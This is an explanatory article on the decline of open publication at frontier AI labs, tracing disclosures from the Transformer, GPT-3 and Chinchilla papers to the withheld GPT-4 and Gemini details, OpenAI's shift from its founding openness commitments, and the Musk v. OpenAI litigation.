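# The decline of open publication at frontier AI labs

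## What did AI labs publish before 2023, and why?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Until about 2022, the leading companies published papers on how they had built their strongest models, often in enough detail for another well-equipped team to try to build a similar model. Since March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 without explaining how it had made the model, most frontier labs have kept that information to themselves.

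Most of these models are large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A company first trains the model on a very large body of text, which is called pre-training. In post-training, it then shapes the model's behaviour with worked examples, human feedback and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

### What a company can disclose

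| Item | What it is | With it, an outsider can... |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The design of the network: its layers, their width, how they connect | build an untrained copy of the network. |
| Parameter count | How many adjustable numbers the network contains | estimate what the model costs to run. |
| Training data | The text and other material the model learned from | check whether test questions, private information or copyrighted books were in it. |
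| Training compute | The number of arithmetic operations in training, measured in FLOP | work out how much of an improvement came from spending more. |
| Pre-training method | The settings and schedule of the first stage | repeat the run, or find a mistake in it. |
| Post-training method | The examples, feedback and rewards of the second stage | trace a behaviour back to what the company rewarded. |
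| Evaluations | The tests the company ran, and the scores | rerun the tests and see whether the scores hold up. |
| Code | The programs that carried out the training | catch details that a written description leaves out. |
| Weights | The values of the parameters after training | run, study and modify the model without asking anyone. |

People often use "openness" to mean three different activities. Publishing research means describing a method or finding so that others can use it. Releasing weights means letting anyone download the trained model, even if the company doesn't disclose the data or method behind it. Being transparent about a product means telling users which model they are using, what its limits are and how the company tested it. A lab can do any one of these without the others. In 2022, for example, DeepMind published a very detailed paper about a model but never released its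 weights.

### Publishing as a hiring promise

Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, developed in universities, and in the 2010s technology companies wanted to hire the researchers who understood it. In *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*, Albergotti (2024) recalls that the companies offered academics higher pay and promised that they could go on publishing. Geoffrey Hinton went to Google and Yann LeCun to Facebook (now Meta), where they had far more computing power than a university could buy, and they shared what they learned with academic researchers by publishing papers. Albergotti recalls that companies also wanted to show off their scientific skill. This is one journalist's retrospective account of a decade, so it isn't enough to establish how much the promise mattered compared with the money.

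Labs probably also had less revenue to lose by publishing before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, when a language model was more a research result than a product.

Researchers at Google Brain, DeepMind, Facebook AI Research and OpenAI worked much as academics did. They posted papers on arXiv, a free online archive, before peer review. They also submitted them to conferences such as NeurIPS and often shared their code. OpenAI promised openness when it was founded as a nonprofit, though in 2019 it delayed the release of its full GPT-2 model over fears of misuse.

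Universities came to depend on companies publishing their research. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a summary of a *Science* article by researchers at MIT and Virginia Tech, reports that industry increasingly dominates the computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers that modern AI research requires. As these became concentrated in companies, academics could learn how the strongest models worked only if the companies told them.

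The paper that did most for Google's competitors came from Google itself. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the Transformer, the design on which later large language models rest. They were trying to improve machine translation. The recurrent networks then in use worked through a sentence one position at a time, so much of the computation had to wait its turn. A Transformer handles all positions of a training sentence at once. For each position it computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query with the keys of the other positions and uses the results to take a weighted average of their values:

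$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The softmax function turns the comparison scores into weights that add up to one. Dividing the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key vector, stops them from growing so large that learning stalls.

"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) left out almost nothing. It gives the number of layers (six for reading the input and six for writing the output), their widths, the optimiser settings and the formula for the learning rate. The training data was a standard public dataset, with about 4.5 million sentence pairs for English to German. The larger model trained for three and a half days on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips, and the paper estimates its training compute at 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. One table shows the effect of changing parts of the design, and the paper ends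 with a link to the code. A university group could have checked all of this on its own hardware.

Rivals could also build on the Transformer, which Google had published. OpenAI's original GPT, from 2018, was a stack of 12 layers of the Transformer's decoder, the half that generates text, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023). Google's BERT came out the same year, and its success set off what that book calls a "gold rush" of ever larger language models. Albergotti quotes Josh Albrecht, chief technology officer of the startup Imbue, as saying that most of the largest and most successful AI companies were building on work from Google or academia.

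### The GPT-3 paper

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), shows how much a commercial lab would once disclose about its best model. It was written to show that a large enough language model can perform a new task from a handful of examples in its prompt, with no further training, but it also documents the model thoroughly.

OpenAI trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and called the largest GPT-3. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (2020) lists each model's dimensions and main training settings. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each 12,288 units wide with 96 attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step), and it was trained on batches of 3.2 million tokens. The architecture is the same as GPT-2's, except that some layers use a sparser form of attention that takes less computation, for which the paper cites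 the source.

They described the data at similar length. The team downloaded 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and cut it down to 570 gigabytes. To do this they trained a classifier to tell curated text from raw web pages, kept mostly the pages that scored well, and deleted near-duplicates. An appendix states the formula that decided whether a page stayed. Then they mixed in better sources and showed some of those to the model several times:

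| Dataset | Share of training mix | Tokens | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered) | 60% | 410 billion | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (pages collected by scraping links) | 22% | 19 billion | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 8% | 12 billion | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 8% | 55 billion | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3% | 3 billion | 3.4 |

OpenAI's GPT-3 paper gave figures specific enough for readers to check its arithmetic. The model trained on 300 billion tokens, 60% of them from Common Crawl. That is 180 billion tokens, or 0.44 passes through Common Crawl's 410 billion, which matches the paper's table. The same calculation for WebText2 gives about 3.5 passes, slightly more than the 2.9 in the table.

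The compute estimate is also open to inspection. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. Training therefore takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens the total compute $C$ is

$$C \approx 6ND = 6 \times (174.6 \times 10^{9}) \times (300 \times 10^{9}) \approx 3.14 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

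Brown and colleagues were able to do similar calculations for Google's T5 and BERT and Facebook's RoBERTa because Google and Facebook had published the models' sizes and token counts.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reports train-test overlap, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in the training data. The team had tried to remove such material before training, but a bug in their filter left some of it in, and they wrote that they could not afford to retrain the model. Instead they searched the training data for strings of words from each test (13 words long in most cases), set aside every test item with a match, and scored GPT-3 again on the rest. The search flagged more than half the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, but many of the matches were false alarms and most scores barely changed. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, it flagged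 29% of items. The score fell by 3 percentage points without them, and the paper marks that result with an asterisk. The team dropped five other benchmarks because the training data contained nearly all of their text. An appendix gives the overlap figures for each dataset.

### Chinchilla and PaLM

DeepMind was still publishing at this level in March 2022, and this time the content was plainly useful to competitors. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) asked how a lab with a fixed compute budget should divide it between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, including OpenAI researchers, had favored a bigger model. They recommended that a lab with ten times the compute make its model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Other labs followed that advice and the GPT-3 setup, and trained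 ever larger models on about 300 billion tokens each.

The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models and, in one of three analyses, fitted their final loss (the error in predicting the next token) with the formula

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is not fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. Holding $6ND$ equal to the compute budget $C$ and minimising $L$ gives a best model size proportional to $C^{a}$, with $a = \beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. This fit gave an $a$ of 0.46, and the other two analyses gave 0.49 and 0.50, compared with 0.73 for Kaplan's team. An exponent of 0.5 means that with ten times the compute, the number of parameters and the amount of text should each grow about 3.2 times. Because Kaplan's team had published its method,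 Hoffmann and colleagues could find the error in the earlier estimate. Kaplan's team had used a single learning-rate schedule for every run length, which made training on less text look worse than it is.

DeepMind built Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, to test the scaling result in its 2022 paper "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models". Its earlier model Gopher used the same compute but had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. DeepMind cautioned that these were its only two comparable runs at large scale. The paper gives Chinchilla's dimensions, its data mixture (45% web pages from DeepMind's own collection, 30% books, the rest from other sources) and the configuration of every model in the study.

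Researchers outside DeepMind tested and extended the Chinchilla paper's results. The chip company Cerebras trained its own family of models, and *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) reports that Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter was also close to optimal on a different, public dataset. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) added the cost of running a model after training, which favours smaller models trained on more text. Its experiments went up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, whereas DeepMind had stayed below about 100. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still repeated the ratio, with the warning that it minimises only loss for a given training budget.

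Google's PaLM followed in April 2022, and Google again disclosed the model's size. PaLM had 540 billion parameters, according to the *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024), or about three times as many as GPT-3. Labs commonly disclosed such figures then. Hoffmann and colleagues compared five of the largest models of the day, from Google, OpenAI, AI21 Labs, DeepMind, and Microsoft with Nvidia, and had parameter and token counts for all five.

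### What the labs already withheld

Even before 2023, labs did not release everything. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 but did not release its weights. The model card for Chinchilla, a short standard summary attached to the paper, lists DeepMind's own researchers as the intended users and states, "We will not make this model available publicly."

OpenAI and DeepMind also kept their training data private. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, describes the origin of Books1 and Books2 only as "internet-based books corpora". The two made up 16% of the text used to train GPT-3, and authors could not tell from the paper whether their books were included. DeepMind gave the size and share of each part of its dataset but did not release it, so Cerebras had to use another one. Cerebras also had to estimate some of DeepMind's loss values from a graph. OpenAI named the type of chip that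 trained GPT-3 but not how many it used or for how long. Google's "Attention Is All You Need" had given both figures for the Transformer.

Before labs became secretive, the cost of compute was already keeping outsiders from reproducing their work. Training GPT-3 took roughly 14,000 times as much compute as training the larger Transformer of 2017. A university could read the GPT-3 paper and still lack the means to repeat its main experiment, and without the weights it couldn't examine the model's internals.

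By the end of 2022, even research papers were becoming scarcer. OpenAI had published a paper on its method of training on human feedback, but it never published an equivalent of the GPT-3 paper for GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first ChatGPT. In *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) had to piece together GPT-3.5's documentation from alignment studies, product announcements and model pages.

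## What did the GPT-4 technical report withhold?

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and, unlike with GPT-3.5, released a long document about the model, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A technical report looks like a scientific paper, but the company publishes it itself, without peer review. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes GPT-4 as a "Transformer-style" model trained to predict the next token in public and licensed data, then trained further with human feedback.

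The GPT-4 technical report contains "no further details about the architecture (including model size)". OpenAI also withheld the chips it used, the amount of training compute, and how it built the dataset and trained the model. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It said it planned to share more with some third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of transparency.

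Three years earlier, Brown and colleagues had disclosed most of these items for GPT-3:

| Item | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 96-layer Transformer, with widths and attention heads | "Transformer-style" |
| Parameter count | 175 billion | Withheld |
| Training data | Five datasets, with sizes and shares | Public and licensed data, mostly from before September 2021 |
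| Training tokens | 300 billion | Withheld |
| Training compute | 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Withheld |
| Hardware | Nvidia V100 chips, number not given | Withheld |
| Pre-training settings | Batch size, learning rate and others | Withheld |
| Post-training | None | Outline of the method, without the data or settings |
| Train-test overlap | Figures for each benchmark | Figures for each exam and benchmark |
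| Weights | Not released | Not released |

OpenAI had disclosed more about GPT-3's training than its own paper on the model did. For *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), a study that otherwise covered Google's models, OpenAI measured how fast GPT-3's chips had run and how much power they drew. But in March 2023, its researchers wouldn't tell a Fortune reporter how many chips GPT-4 had needed or what its carbon footprint was.

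### What the report did contain

Most of the main text describes what GPT-4 could do. It scored around the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, compared with around the 10th for GPT-3.5. On the MMLU exam questions, it scored 86.4%, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI also reported poor results. GPT-4 ranked below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and got 2 out of 5 in AP English Literature.

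The GPT-4 technical report did include some useful findings about training. The model did about as well on multiple-choice exam questions before post-training as after it, so its exam ability seems to come mainly from pre-training. Before post-training, the model's confidence in an answer was also a good guide to whether the answer was right. Post-training made that confidence less reliable, but researchers who wanted to know why had neither the weights nor the post-training data to work with.

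OpenAI also kept checking for overlap between the training data and the test questions. It scored each exam with and without the questions that appeared in GPT-4's training data, and reported the lower score. It dropped the BIG-bench benchmark after finding that parts of it were in the training data, and disclosed that it had deliberately trained GPT-4 on part of GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Outsiders could not verify these checks because they could not search the training data.

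The report came with a system card, a document on a model's risks and safeguards, which covered bias, disinformation, privacy and cybersecurity, among other risks. More than 50 outside experts had tried to make GPT-4 misbehave. The report's safety section also describes part of the post-training method. OpenAI gave a copy of GPT-4 a written rubric and had it classify the model's answers, for example as a refusal in the desired style or as an evasive, rambling one. Those classifications determined the rewards during reinforcement learning. By OpenAI's count, GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did.

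Afridi and colleagues credit the GPT-4 report with setting a precedent by presenting benchmark scores, safety information and plain statements of the model's limits together. That seems fair, since OpenAI told the public a lot about how GPT-4 behaved, but it disclosed very little about how it had made the model.

### The scaling prediction

The report does contain one result about how OpenAI trains models. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models. It assumed that loss depends on training compute $C$ as follows:

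$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

Here $c$ is the loss that no amount of compute removes. The exponent $b$ is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. To make such a prediction, a team trains several small models the same way it will train the large one and measures the loss of each. It then finds the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ that best fit these measurements and extends the curve to the compute of the large run.

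Suppose, using invented numbers, that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the removable error by a fifth. OpenAI's small models used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, a gap of four tenfold increases. GPT-4's predicted removable error would then be 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41%, of the largest small model's. OpenAI made its real prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, and reported that the final loss matched it closely.

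OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for every group except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

Nobody outside OpenAI could check the loss prediction. On its graph, OpenAI set GPT-4's compute to 1 and showed the other models as fractions of it. If $C_4$ is GPT-4's true compute and $x = C/C_4$ is the number on the axis, the formula becomes

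$$L = (aC_4^{\,b})\,x^{b} + c$$

The constant in front of $x^b$ includes GPT-4's compute, $C_4$. A different $C_4$ gives exactly the same curve if $a$ changes to compensate, so the graph would look the same whether training GPT-4 took 10<sup>24</sup> operations or 10<sup>26</sup>.

The GPT-4 technical report shows that GPT-4's final loss lies on the line predicted from smaller models. To test the prediction method, outsiders would need to train small models the same way, but OpenAI withheld how it trained them. OpenAI also measured the loss on its internal code, which no one else has.

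### "We were wrong"

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founder, defended the secrecy in interviews published the day after the announcement. He told The Verge that the main reason was competition (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, 2023). He said GPT-4 had taken nearly all of OpenAI a very long time to build, and many companies wanted to do the same. "The safety side is not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side," he said, though he expected that to change as models became capable of more harm.

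Sutskever gave Fortune the same ranking, saying OpenAI was secretive primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*).

When The Verge also asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever answered, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He said that open-sourcing artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can learn any intellectual task a human can) made no sense if it was going to be extremely powerful. He expected this to be obvious to everyone within a few years.

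His answer conflates two of the things "openness" can mean, releasing a model's weights and describing the model. OpenAI hadn't released GPT-3's weights either. In 2023 it stopped describing its best model, and an argument against letting anyone download a dangerous system doesn't by itself explain why a company should hide the system's parameter count.

A month later, in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), Sutskever accepted that open-source AI keeps power from concentrating among those who build it, but thought open-sourcing powerful future models would be irresponsible. He conceded that current capability was "not that high". His prediction of a consensus did not hold even inside OpenAI. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later wrote on Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, though VICE quotes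 him saying that not all his colleagues agreed.

Vincent also asked Sutskever about copyright, since AI companies were already facing lawsuits over their training data. Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI kept it private for much the same reason as it withheld the parameter count. He did not answer when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data.

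Most early reactions to the secrecy were negative. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at the data company Nomic AI, complained on Twitter that OpenAI had disclosed "*nothing*" about the contents of its training set in a 98-page paper. He told The Verge that people need to know what a model learned from to judge where it will fail, and compared GPT-4 to a self-driving car that might never have trained in snow. This is a strong objection to hiding the data but a weaker one to hiding the parameter count, from which users could learn almost nothing about where GPT-4 is unreliable.

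William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, said OpenAI had every right to make a business decision but was setting a "bad precedent". He asked how outside researchers were supposed to suggest fixes when the model went wrong. Sutskever granted that having more people study the models had merit, and pointed out that OpenAI had given some academic institutions access.

Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI's reasons for withholding details were good but worried about the centralisation of power. She said individual companies should not be making these decisions, and independent third parties should have a larger role in judging the risks.

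### Google and Anthropic

Google made a similar change between PaLM and PaLM 2. For PaLM (April 2022), *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of such systems, lists 540 billion parameters, 780 billion training tokens and half a dozen changes to the standard design. Those numbers are enough to calculate the training compute as 6 × 540 billion × 780 billion, or about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. For PaLM 2 (May 2023), the *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* reports only that the model came in four sizes, named Gecko, Otter, Bison and Unicorn, and used fewer parameters than PaLM.

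Google released Gemini in December 2023. *Gemini* (2023) gives parameter counts for the two smallest versions, 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion, which Google designed to run on devices such as phones. Its sections on design, hardware and data don't give parameter counts for the larger versions, Pro and Ultra. They also omit the number of chips, the number of training tokens, the training compute and the proportions of the data mixture.

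Understanding AI's *Google Gemini and the future of large language models* said that Google's 62-page Gemini report had four paragraphs on architecture, and complained that Google had kept the most interesting details "under wraps".

Google disclosed more about its engineering. It described how it linked groups of 4,096 chips across several data centres and kept copies of the model in memory so that training could resume quickly after a hardware failure. For the largest job, the share of time spent on useful new work rose from 85% to 97%. These details probably didn't help universities, but they were useful to the few organisations that train models at that scale.

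The GPT-4 technical report left out the model's data mixture, which matters because Google concluded from an experiment that benchmark results depend on what is in the pre-training data. Google trained Gemini Ultra for a hundred extra steps on web pages that corresponded to the training set of HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and the model's score rose to 96.0%, compared with 92.3% for GPT-4. Google chose instead to report a decontaminated HellaSwag score under different test conditions.

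Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and its risks on the blog thezvi, approved of Google's limited disclosure, remarking that the section on training data "wisely says little".

In February 2024 Albergotti reported that leading AI companies were asking employees to keep their results secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers. When he asked the chief executive of one major AI company whether it planned to publish its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were crazy. Anthropic told him that it would still publish all its safety research but was holding back findings on capabilities for competitive reasons. Meta was the exception because it was still publishing its research and had partly opened its Llama models.

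Albergotti didn't say which companies had told staff to stop, or how many, so his article shows that the practice existed but not how common it was. Daniel Zhang of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence told him that big technology companies still published many papers but had become less likely to explain how their most advanced models worked.

### Estimating what the labs withhold

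Outsiders now often have to estimate how much compute a model's training took. If a lab discloses the parameter count ($N$) and the number of training tokens ($D$), they can still use the $6ND$ formula from the GPT-3 paper. *UberWeb* (2026) applies it to more than a dozen open models.

In newer mixture-of-experts models, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and only those count towards the training compute. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion per token. It was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Someone who knew only the total parameter count would overestimate the compute by a factor of about 31.

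For GPT-4, outsiders have had to rely on unconfirmed figures. Klu's *Everything We Know About GPT-4*, a software vendor's web page, lists about 1.8 trillion parameters in a mixture-of-experts design, 13 trillion training tokens, and 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. With numbers like these, an outsider can estimate compute from the hardware:

$$C \approx \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{seconds} \times \text{utilisation}$$

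Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually reach. An A100 can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second in the number format commonly used for training. Assuming utilisation was between 30% and 50%, training GPT-4 took between 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> and 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, roughly 60 to 110 times as much as GPT-3. That range allows only for uncertainty about utilisation and the length of the run. An error in the chip count would change the estimate by the same proportion.

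The token count can be used as a partial check. With 13 trillion tokens, the $6ND$ formula gives the same compute range only if GPT-4 used about 230 to 430 billion of its parameters for each token. That is possible for a mixture-of-experts model, but Klu's list does not include the number of parameters used per token. A match would still be weak confirmation if all the numbers came from the same leak.

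Google disclosed that it chose the number of training tokens for its largest Gemini models by following the method of Hoffmann and colleagues in the Chinchilla paper. An outsider could use that method to estimate a model's data and compute, but they would have to guess the model's size, and the result would depend on which of DeepMind's fits they used. For a model with 520 billion parameters, one fit in the paper gives 13.4 trillion tokens and 4.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Another gives 43.5 trillion tokens and 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, more than three times as much compute.

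## How did OpenAI go from promising openness to keeping its methods secret?

OpenAI had been retreating from openness for several years when it withheld GPT-4's design. Its founders privately discussed limits on openness before they announced the organisation. It stopped releasing the weights of its best models almost three years before it stopped explaining how it trained them. Many of the emails documenting this became public through a dispute with Elon Musk, a co-founder who left in 2018, started the rival xAI and sued OpenAI in 2024.

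### The founding promise

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He suggested a structure in which "the tech belongs to the world" through a nonprofit, according to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the founders' correspondence. But that November, in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published, he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

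OpenAI (2015) announced itself on 11 December as a nonprofit that did not need to make money. It said researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and that it would share any patents with the world. Fortune (2015) contrasted this with labs that often shared papers but let commercial interests guide their research. The announcement did not require anyone to publish, and it left out the exception for dangerous technology that Altman had described three weeks earlier.

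OpenAI's legal commitment was looser still. Its certificate of incorporation, filed in Delaware the same month, states that the company "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". The words "seek" and "when applicable" left a lot to the board's discretion.

On 2 January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's research director, wrote to Musk and Altman about an article that questioned whether AI should be open, given the risk of a "hard takeoff", in which an AI's abilities grow too fast for anyone to react. He summarised the article's concern that, if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as its research advanced. He wrote that the company's name was a promise that AI would benefit everyone once it existed,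 and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied, "Yup."

VentureBeat also quotes Sutskever as saying that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". So within a month of the launch, OpenAI's research director privately regarded full openness as temporary and as useful for hiring, neither of which the public had heard.

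### From people to computing power

Recruitment mattered most when OpenAI thought its main shortage was people. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that AI was held back by a lack of ideas, that top people produced them, and that large computing clusters were less important. By June 2017 he had changed his mind, writing that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly and that OpenAI needed ten times as many graphics chips within a month or two. In July he proposed going from 600 chips to 5,000 and increasing the hardware budget exponentially every year.

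The emails show the founders turning to a for-profit structure to raise money. They don't discuss publication policy at this point, but one can infer that publishing attracts researchers and does little to attract investors who want a return. The emails also show an early worry about security. That same month Musk forwarded an article on China's AI plans and warned that "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", which he thought might be another reason to change course.

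The founders couldn't agree on who would control a for-profit company, and Musk resigned from the board in February 2018. In March, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. A January 2026 court ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw), quotes an email from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort to gather talent so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

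OpenAI told the public about the coming change a month later, in its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018. OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research at the time, but expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing in future, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Anyone who joined or donated after that had been warned that OpenAI expected to publish less for safety and security reasons, but OpenAI did not give competition or revenue as a reason in the Charter.

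### GPT-2 and the Microsoft deal

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive text in bulk, for example in the kind of influence campaigns that *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) mentions. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. A paper described the model from the start, although OpenAI kept the training data private. OpenAI was not yet selling a language model, so it had little commercial reason for the delay.

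In March 2019 the OpenAI nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, whose investors could earn returns up to a cap. It then moved all its employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the subsidiary, according to a court order published by FindLaw.

Microsoft agreed in July to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. A companion agreement gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to commercialise one of OpenAI's models for a year. The agreement barred OpenAI from making that model open source during that year, regardless of the risk of misuse.

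### GPT-3 behind an API

In April 2020 OpenAI amended its certificate of incorporation, replacing a statement that it would seek to "open source" its technology for the public benefit with one that it would seek to "distribute" it. OpenAI then sold access to its technology, which is one way to distribute it.

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May and opened an API (application programming interface) in June. The API let customers' software send text to OpenAI's computers and receive the model's answer, while the weights stayed with OpenAI. The company gave three reasons for not open-sourcing the models: sales would help pay for its research, the models were too expensive for most people to run, and it could cut off customers who misused them. When Microsoft obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September, Musk said publicly, "This does seem like the opposite of open".

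Björkegren dates the secrecy about training procedures, as well as weights, from GPT-3. That is too early for the procedures, since the GPT-3 paper described them at length. OpenAI closed the weights first:

| Model | Year | Did OpenAI describe how it made the model? | Could outsiders download the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | Mostly | Yes, in stages |
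| GPT-3 | 2020 | Mostly | No |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | Only in pieces | No |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | No | No |

### Did OpenAI break a promise?

Musk's 2024 complaint accused OpenAI of becoming a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, as Fortune (2024) reported. Critics who share this view think OpenAI's name and charitable purpose told donors and recruits what they were supporting. The founding documents partly support these critics. OpenAI said it would encourage publication and seek to open-source its technology, and it raised about $133 million in donations between 2016 and 2020. But the documents' wording was too hedged to amount to a promise to publish everything.

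The complaint on behalf of recruits is stronger in one respect, because Sutskever wrote in an email that openness would help with hiring. The email does not show how many people joined for that reason, or whether they would still have joined if they had known his plans.

Critics also suspect that safety was a pretext. Björkegren mentions observers who pointed out that the secrecy began when the models became economically useful, so that their makers could keep more of the value. But a model good enough to sell is also more useful to a propagandist, so the timing fits both explanations. The Microsoft contract is better evidence of a commercial motive. GPT-2 counts against the idea that safety was always just an excuse.

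OpenAI (2024) answered Musk that March by publishing some of the emails. It argued that its mission was to ensure that everyone benefits from artificial general intelligence, and that this had never implied giving the technology away. It said it was meeting the mission by making tools widely available, including a free version of its product that hundreds of millions of people used. It quoted Sutskever's 2016 email and Musk's reply, "Yup", to show that Musk had understood this from the start. In the body of the post, it cut the quotation just before the parenthesis about recruitment.

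The emails support OpenAI's claim that its founders agreed early to share less, but they are a poor defence of the reason it later gave. In January 2016 Sutskever was worried that an unscrupulous person might build unsafe AI, and Musk said "Yup" to that concern. In 2023 Sutskever told reporters that OpenAI was withholding GPT-4's details mainly because of competition. The agreement was also private, so outsiders could not have relied on it when deciding whether to give OpenAI their money or time.

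### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk first sued OpenAI in state court in February 2024, dropped that case in June, and filed a new one in federal court in August. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on. Fortune (2025) reported that she thought much would depend on whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, which requires a recipient to use a gift for the specific charitable purpose the donor attached to it.

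Musk had given about $38 million. He testified that he had done so on the condition that OpenAI be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI (2025) replied in a motion that the donations were for its general purposes. It argued that the only restrictions Musk's lawyers could identify were the commitments in OpenAI's own public documents, and that every gift to a charity comes with such commitments. It added that Musk had lost any right to enforce conditions by giving through intermediaries.

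In January 2026, the judge let the claim go to trial because she found a genuine dispute about whether Musk had attached the two conditions. She also rejected the argument that a donor's condition must go beyond what the charity already does. A gift to a university "to support medical research" can create a trust, she noted, even though research is part of the university's ordinary work. By the same reasoning, Musk could in principle have made his gifts conditional on OpenAI remaining an open-source nonprofit. This was the closest the court came to ruling on openness. His separate fraud claim rested on assurances that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and the judge identified no similar assurance about publishing.

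On 18 May, after a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit unfairly), according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. Musk maintained that he only understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation in 2023. But he had called its Microsoft licence "the opposite of open" in September 2020, almost four years before he filed the federal suit.

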